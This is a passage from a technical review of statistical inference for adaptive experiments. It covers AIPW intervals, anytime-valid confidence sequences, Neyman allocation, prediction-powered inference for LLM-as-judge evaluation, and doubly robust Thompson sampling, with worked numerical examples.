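Weighting can make estimates less accurate in this setting. When the simulation with drifting outcomes gave the leading option 80 percent of assignments after round 50, the weighted estimates were 9.0 too low for the worse option and 8.0 too high for the better one, overstating the true difference of 100.5 by 17. Plain weighting by inverse propensities was off by less than 1. Outcomes rose over time, and the weights favored later outcomes for the better option, whose propensities had increased, and earlier outcomes for the worse option, whose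 propensities had fallen.

The paper therefore keeps equal weights and shows when the ordinary interval is valid for AIPW. The accumulated variance has to settle, which happens if the propensities and predictions each either converge or depend only on fairly recent rounds. The other condition is that no single round dominates. With bounded outcomes and predictions, this holds if the propensities fall slightly more slowly than T^(−1/2). This agrees with the table of falling coverage, where the intervals began to fail when the propensities fell faster than that.

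The usual standard error is too large for this narrower target. In the running example with 1,000 cases and correct models, the standard error is 0.027 for the population mean but 0.022 for the mean of those cases. For a difference between two options, the excess variance comes from differences in individual effects, which nobody can observe directly. The paper reduces this excess by using the variation left over after prediction, so the interval is narrower if the predictions are good.

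Fitting the predictions only to earlier participants can also help in an ordinary randomised experiment. In a simulation with 2,000 people and even assignment, a random forest fitted to everyone's data gave 95 percent intervals that covered the true effect only 69 percent of the time. When the forest was fitted only to earlier participants and the improved standard error was used, coverage was 96.5 percent. Two-fold cross-fitting gave equally good coverage with slightly narrower intervals, although the paper notes that it may lack a theoretical guarantee in the fixed-outcome setting.

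### The value of an improved policy

After an experiment, an organisation may want to know whether a personalised policy is worth building. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs a confidence interval for the value of the best policy in a chosen class minus the value of a baseline, such as picking at random. If the upper limit is below the cost of personalisation, the policy is not worth building.

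Learning the best policy and evaluating it on the same data would be double-dipping. There is a further difficulty when several policies are equally good, for example because some patients do not respond to any treatment. The learned policy can then keep switching between them, and the usual large-sample theory breaks down. The method works round by round:

1. Find the policy with the highest estimated value on all earlier records, giving record s the weight s^(−α) because later records are noisier.
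2. Use the next record to estimate that policy's advantage over the baseline, by inverse probability weighting.
3. Average these estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated conditional standard deviation.

The estimate's error is ordinary noise plus the amount by which the learned policies fall short of the best one. Previously known bounds allowed this shortfall to be of the same order as the standard error, which would have made the interval invalid. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that for any fixed population the shortfall eventually becomes smaller than the standard error. They don't establish how much data this takes, and until then the estimate will tend to be too low.

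Whitehouse and colleagues' method allows any α below 1, whereas Bibaut and colleagues' variance estimate requires an α of at most 1/3. This matters because an algorithm with the best possible worst-case reward needs an α of at least 1/2. The method allows the wider range because the error in the estimated variance only has to be small relative to the variance itself, which grows as propensities fall. The analyst can reduce computing time by refitting the policy each time the data double, so 16,000 records need only four fits after an initial 1,000.

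In simulations, the intervals typically reached their stated coverage and were narrower than the alternatives. Whitehouse and colleagues also reanalysed an adaptive experiment on job assistance in Jordan. Their estimates were generally more cautious than those of the original Bayesian analysis, which assumed a single best policy. The researchers still found that personalisation improved employment among Syrian refugees.

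### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

The intervals so far are valid only at a single sample size chosen in advance. If someone checks an ordinary 95 percent interval at ten equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19 percent. Someone who decides when to stop by looking at these intervals can therefore report one that misses more than 5 percent of the time.

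A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true mean at once with probability 95 percent, so it remains valid whenever the experiment stops. The idea is like a gambler betting against each candidate value of the mean. For each candidate, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new outcome at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The interval consists of the candidates against which the gambler has never reached 20 units.

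One version goes back to work by Herbert Robbins around 1970. After n draws from an option, the interval is the plain average plus or minus

σ·√{(n + ρ)·log[(n + ρ)/(0.0025·ρ)]} / n,

where σ is 1/2 for outcomes between 0 and 1, and the analyst sets ρ in advance to choose where the interval is tightest. With ρ = 100:

| Draws from the option | Ordinary interval, outcomes with standard deviation 0.5 | Valid at any time |
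|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.098 | ±0.183 |
| 1,000 | ±0.031 | ±0.048 |
| 10,000 | ±0.010 | ±0.016 |

The formula for the interval uses no propensities. Its coverage guarantee holds for every n at once, so it also holds for whatever n the algorithm produces, even if the algorithm is deterministic. The plain average is still biased, but the interval is wide enough to allow for that. The analyst needs to know the range of the outcomes or a bound on their variance.

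Hadad and colleagues included confidence sequences by Howard and colleagues in their simulations. The sequences covered the true value more often than their stated confidence level and were often wider than the weighted intervals. Hadad and colleagues recommend either these sequences or the two-point scheme for similar applications. For policies that depend on context, Karampatziakis and colleagues and Waudby-Smith and colleagues have developed bounds that are valid at any time.

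### Choosing an interval

The main considerations are whether the propensities are known, how fast they fall and whether the stopping point was planned.

| Situation | Suitable interval | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Known propensities that settle and fall more slowly than t^(−1/2), planned stop | Unweighted AIPW | Wide if some propensities are small |
| Known propensities that may not settle but fall more slowly than 1/t, no contexts, planned stop | AIPW with two-point weights | Biased if outcomes drift |
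| Known propensities that depend on context and fall no faster than about t^(−1/3), planned stop | Weights from the estimated conditional variance | Biased if the population changes |
| Unplanned stop, unknown propensities or a deterministic algorithm, no contexts | Confidence sequence around the plain average | Usually wider, and needs a limit on the outcomes |
| Value of the best policy in a class, known propensities, planned stop | Round-by-round learning and evaluation | May need a large sample |

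If outcomes may have drifted, unweighted AIPW is safer as long as the propensities stayed high enough. Plotting each option's average outcome by date is a simple check for drift. If the propensities are unknown and depend on context, the analyst has to estimate them, and the interval then relies on the stronger conditions of Kato and colleagues, including a logging policy that converges.

The analyst should choose the interval before seeing the estimates, because picking the most favourable of several valid intervals lowers coverage below the stated level. If a planned experiment ends early because of its results, the fixed-horizon intervals no longer apply, and the analyst should use a confidence sequence instead.

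## Choosing which outcomes to observe next

Once an experiment is over, nobody can change a propensity of 0.01. Someone who is still collecting data can choose the propensities, and the variance formula shows how. As before, the lowest attainable variance for a mean is

(1/n) · { Var(m(X)) + E[ σ²(X)/π(X) ] },

and only the second term depends on whose outcomes we observe. For a fixed number of observations, this term is smallest when π(X) is proportional to σ(X), the standard deviation of the outcome among cases with the same context. Observations should therefore go where outcomes are hardest to predict.

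In the running example, the standard deviations are 0.40 for the first kind of case and 0.49 for the second. The best propensities for observing 500 of the 1,000 outcomes are 0.45 and 0.55. The second term then falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and the data are as informative as 550 complete cases instead of 324. Observing half of each kind would do almost as well, so nearly all of this gain comes from abandoning the propensities of 0.8 and 0.2.

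### Two treatments with different variability

For the difference between two treatments, the part of the variance that depends on assignment is

σ₁²/π + σ₂²/(1 − π),

where π is the probability of the first treatment. Suppose the outcomes have standard deviations of 3 and 1. An even split gives 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Assigning 75 percent to the first treatment gives 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, so 1,600 participants provide as much precision as 2,000 would with an even split.

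With an even split, an extra participant on the first treatment reduces the variance nine times as much as one on the second. Moving participants from the second treatment to the first therefore lowers the variance until the two reductions are equal, which happens when the group sizes are proportional to the standard deviations. This is called Neyman allocation. In *Sigmoid-FTRL*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, and the idea of learning the allocation during the experiment to Herbert Robbins in 1952.

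The even split is nearly as efficient as the best allocation when outcomes vary by similar amounts under the two treatments. If one standard deviation is twice the other, the best allocation needs 10 percent fewer participants than the even split, and if the ratio is 1.5, only 4 percent fewer. For yes-or-no outcomes with success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, it needs 6 percent fewer.

### Learning the allocation during a trial

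The standard deviations are usually unknown at the start, so an adaptive trial estimates them as it runs. Kato, Ishihara and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Adaptive Experimental Design for Average Treatment Effect Estimation*, do the following for each participant t:

1. Use the earlier participants' results to estimate the mean and variance of the outcome under each treatment, given the context.
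2. Calculate the Neyman allocation from the estimated standard deviations.
3. Mix it with an even split, which gets a weight of 1/√t.
4. Assign the treatment at random with the resulting probability, and record that probability.

The mixing keeps propensities above a minimum that shrinks as the study goes on. The 100th participant has at least a 5 percent chance of receiving each treatment, and the 10,000th has at least a 0.5 percent chance. At the end, the analyst computes AIPW scores, using predictions for each participant that are fitted only to data from previous participants. The confidence interval needs the precautions for adaptive data described earlier.

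If the analyst plans to use weighting alone, step 2 should use the root mean square of the outcomes instead of their standard deviation, because this method does not subtract the predictable part of each outcome.

In their main simulation, five context variables strongly affected the outcome, the true treatment effect was 0.5, and the unpredictable parts of the outcome had standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.3. The results over 1,000 trials were:

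| Method | Mean squared error, 150 participants | Mean squared error, 300 participants | Trials that detected the effect, 300 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even assignment | 0.145 | 0.073 | 46% |
| Adaptive assignment, weighting | 0.161 | 0.081 | 41% |
| Adaptive assignment, AIPW | 0.064 | 0.025 | 88% |
| Best assignment, perfect predictions | 0.008 | 0.004 | 100% |

Adaptive AIPW cut the error by about two thirds at 300 participants, but judging by the second row, most of this gain came from the outcome model and little from the assignment. The even trial's error is about what a plain difference between averages would have, with no use of the context. According to the variance formula, an even trial with perfect predictions would have had an error of 0.0097 at 150 participants, and the best assignment would have lowered this only to 0.0081.

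Adapting too quickly can do worse than splitting participants evenly. *Clip-OGD* (2023) describes a design for the weighting estimator in which the floor starts at 0.5 and falls over time. With 4,000 participants, it is 0.24 by the 100th and 0.14 by the last. In a simulation based on a study of small businesses in Egypt, this design needed about 4,000 participants to match an even split and did better with more. A simpler design used a short first stage to estimate the allocation and then kept it fixed. When the first 100 participants were unlike the rest, the simpler design did worse than an even split, even in large samples.

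Chen and colleagues adapt the assignment and a linear outcome model together. They tested their design on data from the same Egyptian study, using recorded profits and revenue as stand-ins for the outcomes under two treatments. At every sample size they tried, it had a lower variance than assigning treatments evenly with AIPW and than adaptive designs built for weighting. With fewer than about 2,500 participants, using the three most informative context variables worked better than using all twelve, because every coefficient has to be estimated during the experiment.

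Another option is to update the probabilities only a few times, which makes a trial easier to run when outcomes arrive late. Li and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments*, tested this on 2,400 interactions between members of the public and four AI medical assistants. The outcome was whether the person chose the right course of action for a medical scenario. They resampled the data to simulate new experiments that compared three assistants with the fourth. Their AIPW design reduced the mean squared error by 4 to 5 percent compared with uniform assignment when it used the two most useful context variables to set the probabilities. With all six variables, the gain was clear at only one of three sample sizes. Another design assigns the assistants in almost exactly the intended proportions within groups of similar people, so the final estimate needs no outcome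 model. It reduced the error by up to 8 percent. Knowing the best probabilities from the start would have reduced the error by 5 or 6 percent with independent random assignment, and by 5 to 13 percent with balanced groups. Such gains are more likely to justify a more complicated experiment when each participant is expensive.

Some experimenters can also choose whom to recruit. *Active Adaptive Experimental Design for Treatment Effect Estimation with Covariate Choice* (Kato, Oga and colleagues, 2024) shows that optimising the mix of participants along with the treatment probabilities lowers the attainable variance further.

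### Buying labels when predictions are cheap

In many studies a prediction f(X) costs almost nothing, but the true outcome, or label, requires an expert or a laboratory test. The analyst gets a prediction for every case and buys labels for a random subset, with labelling probabilities π(X). This is a missing-outcome problem with known propensities, so AIPW with f as the outcome model is exactly unbiased if f was fitted to other data. Its variance is

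(1/n) · { Var(Y) + E[ (1/π(X) − 1)·(Y − f(X))² ] }.

The first term is the variance if every outcome were labelled, and the second is the variance added by leaving some unlabelled. The labelling probabilities π affect the variance only through the average of (Y − f)²/π, which is smallest when π is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error.

In this example, two equally large groups have root-mean-square prediction errors of 0.4 and 0.1, and the budget allows one label for every four cases. The last column shows what happens if the analyst mixes up the two groups.

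| Plan | Labelled in the group thought harder to predict | Labelled in the other group | Variance factor | Factor if the groups are mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Proportional to error | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Halfway between | 32.5% | 17.5% | 0.27 | 0.47 |

For example, the factor for the second plan is ½ × (0.16/0.4 + 0.01/0.1) = 0.25. Uniform labelling would need to label 34 percent of cases to match it. A mix-up leaves the estimate unbiased but makes its variance more than twice that of uniform labelling. The halfway plan gives up little of the gain and limits this increase in variance, so it seems a sensible choice when the error estimates come from a small pilot.

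### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers who build AI systems now often have a language model rate the systems' outputs and ask people to rate only some of them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the language model's average rating on the outputs people didn't rate and subtracts its average error on the ones they did.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 answers and people check 100 of them, chosen at random. The model accepts 70 percent of the 900 unchecked answers and 72 of the 100 checked ones, of which people accept 60. PPI estimates the human acceptance rate as 0.70 − (0.72 − 0.60) = 0.58. AIPW with a labelling probability of 0.1 gives 0.702 − 0.12 = 0.582. The small difference arises because AIPW averages the model's ratings over all 1,000 answers. Both estimates have the form

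(human average) + λ·(model's average on unchecked answers − model's average on checked answers),

with λ = 1 for PPI and λ = 0.9, the unchecked share, for AIPW with the raw ratings. A later version called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. This amounts to rescaling the model's ratings before using them as AIPW's predictions.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these estimators with the Rogan–Gladen method from epidemiology. That method estimates how often the judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones, and works back from the judge's overall acceptance rate. Suppose people would accept 60 percent of all answers, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the good ones and rejects 70 percent of the bad ones. With 900 unchecked and 100 checked answers, their formulas give:

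| Method | Expected estimate | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings alone | 0.66 | 0.016 |
| 100 human ratings alone | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.60 | 0.067 |
| PPI | 0.60 | 0.045 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.60 | 0.040 |

Using only the model's ratings gives a precise but biased estimate. Rogan–Gladen removes the bias but is less precise here than using the human ratings alone. With PPI++, the 100 human ratings give about the same precision as 153 human ratings would without the model. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that PPI++ is efficient for yes-or-no ratings. For ratings with more levels, a flexible regression of the human rating on the model's rating can be more precise than PPI++, as the general theory of AIPW suggests.

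### How many human ratings a study needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a method for planning such studies. Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a model, N the number of outputs the model rates, and R² the share of the variance in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. If every output has the same labelling probability π, the required π solves

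N/n* = 1 + (1/π − 1)·(1 − R²),

and the study needs πN human ratings. For n* = 200, this gives:

| R² | Human ratings, N = 400 | Human ratings, N = 2,000 | Minimum, however large N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The minimum is n*·(1 − R²), so a judge with a low R² barely reduces the number of outcomes that must be observed, even if it rates millions of outputs. Once N is about ten times n*, more automated ratings hardly help.

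Judges are often better at some tasks than at others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which the agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose a model rates 500 outputs of each of two types, with an R² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other, and n* is again 200. The design that needs the fewest human ratings labels 6.5 percent of the first type and 12.1 percent of the second, for a total of 94. Labelling both types at the same rate takes about 102 ratings, and a badly chosen split of 30 and 9 percent takes 195.

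Using the model's ratings therefore saves 98 of the 200 human ratings, and varying the labelling rate saves only eight more. In Kim's calculations, varying the rate saved up to 12.9 percent when the two values of R² were 0.8 and 0.1, but just over 2 percent when they were 0.6 and 0.3. It also saved more when most outputs were of the type that the model rated accurately.

These figures are calculated from the formula and depend on a value of R² that usually comes from a pilot study. If an analyst plans for 0.7 with 2,000 outputs and 65 human ratings, but the true value is 0.4, the study will have the precision of about 106 human ratings instead of the expected 200. The estimate will still be unbiased, and the lost precision will show up as a wider interval.

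### When the human ratings are a biased sample

The guarantee from known labelling probabilities holds only if raters rate the outputs they receive and resemble the people whose opinions matter. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) point out that paid raters tend to be younger than the users of, say, a healthcare chatbot, and may decline to rate sensitive material. The propensities are then unknown again, so the estimate depends on both the propensity model and the outcome model.

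Their estimator is a version of AIPW that averages predicted human ratings over the target population and corrects the average with weighted prediction errors. The predictions draw on a language model told to answer as a person with given characteristics. Each error's weight is the share of that type of rater and output in the target population, divided by its share in the study and by the probability that such a rater finishes. For example, if older people make up 70 percent of users but 40 percent of raters, and half of the older raters finish, each completed rating from an older person gets a weight of (0.70/0.40)/0.5 = 3.5.

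In tests with fully and partly simulated ratings, standard PPI intervals often missed the true average when the sample was biased. The doubly robust intervals kept their coverage under stronger bias, as long as one of the two models was good enough. The method still assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, participants and non-participants would give the same output the same rating on average.

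### Filling in the rewards of unchosen actions

Bandit algorithms also decide what to observe next, but usually to earn reward. Many learn only from the context and reward of the chosen action. Kim, Kim and Paik (2021), in *Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling with Linear Payoffs*, instead use an AIPW score as the reward for each action in every round.

In their setting, each of N actions has its own context vector Xᵢ with d entries, and the mean reward is Xᵢᵀβ for an unknown vector β that all actions share. In each round, the algorithm:

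1. draws a random version of β for each action from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, and picks the action with the highest resulting reward;
2. draws again if the chance of picking that action was below a threshold of about 1/(N + 1);
3. observes the reward Y of the chosen action, and gives each action i the value Xᵢᵀβ̌ + (1{A = i}/πᵢ)·(Y − Xᵢᵀβ̌), where β̌ is an estimate from earlier rounds; and
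4. re-estimates β by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero, using the contexts and filled-in rewards of all actions in all rounds.

Suppose three articles have predicted click rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The algorithm shows the second, which it had a 0.5 probability of choosing, and the visitor clicks. The filled-in rewards are 0.5, 0.4 + 0.6/0.5 = 1.6, and 0.3.

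The algorithm's propensities are known, so protection against a wrong propensity model is unnecessary. The benefit comes from step 4, where the regression includes every action's context, so its variation grows steadily whichever actions the algorithm chooses. An ordinary algorithm's regression includes only the contexts of chosen actions, and those choices depend on past luck. The redrawing in step 2 keeps the weights moderate without the bias that clipping would add. With ten actions, a chosen action's weight stays below 11 as long as the redrawing succeeds.

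The usual measure of performance is regret, here the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. For Thompson sampling with linear rewards, the best previous guarantee was of order d^(3/2)·√T, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of context variables and T is the number of rounds. Kim and colleagues prove a bound of order d·√T in many cases, which is five times smaller when d is 25, ignoring constants. The bound requires contexts that are independent between rounds and vary enough in every direction. If some context variables are nearly redundant, the advantage can disappear. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the algorithm loses less reward in practice.

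They therefore ran simulations with 10 or 20 actions, 20 or 30 context variables and 20,000 rounds. Their algorithm had lower regret than standard linear Thompson sampling and a version that uses inverse probability weighting, especially with more variables. The algorithm's estimate of β was also much more stable in the early rounds. The evidence is limited to ten repetitions of each simulation, with rewards that really were linear.

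An earlier algorithm, *Doubly-Robust Lasso Bandit* (2019), fills in rewards when there are many context variables but only a few matter. Its regret bound does not depend on the number of actions and grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. *Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the approach to rewards such as clicks, whose mean is a nonlinear function of Xᵢᵀβ.

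### Earning reward or learning about rejected options

The algorithm learns about a rejected action mostly from other actions, through the shared β, since filling in rewards adds no information about actions that were never tried. If the linear model is wrong for the rejected action, few observations will show the error. The redrawing step makes this worse for later analysis, because an action below the threshold has almost no chance of selection, which leaves AIPW almost no data to correct its predicted mean.

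*Clip-OGD* shows how this conflict affects any algorithm whose lost reward is guaranteed to grow no faster than T^q, where T is the number of observations and q is between 0 and 1. For some sequences of outcomes, the variance of the weighting estimate of the difference between two options falls no faster than T^(−q), whereas an even split achieves 1/T. With q = ½, a hundred times as much data cuts the standard error to about a third, compared with a tenth under an even split.

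The size of the trade-off is easy to see with 10,000 visitors and two advertisements that have click rates of 0.5 and 0.4. If the site assigns visitors at random in fixed proportions, the results are approximately:

| Visitors who see the worse advertisement | Clicks lost | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.049 |

Showing the worse advertisement to 10 percent of visitors avoids four fifths of the loss and still measures the difference fairly well. At 1 percent, the site loses 90 fewer clicks, but the standard error is half the difference. A floor on the propensities therefore gives up some clicks for a more precise estimate, and its level should depend on whether anyone will need the estimate later.

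Past experiments can help researchers decide whether a bandit is worth running. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, used doubly robust estimates from simulated trials that assigned treatments evenly to predict how adaptive policies would perform. Policies that used the context beat fixed ones when the best treatment differed between contexts, but offered little benefit otherwise.

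Neyman allocation has the opposite problem, because it ignores how good each treatment is. It can expose more people to a harmful treatment if that treatment's outcomes are more variable, although Kato and colleagues argue that efficient trials expose fewer. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 1, Neyman allocation reduces the trial from 2,000 participants to 1,600 but raises the number who receive the more variable treatment from 1,000 to 1,200.
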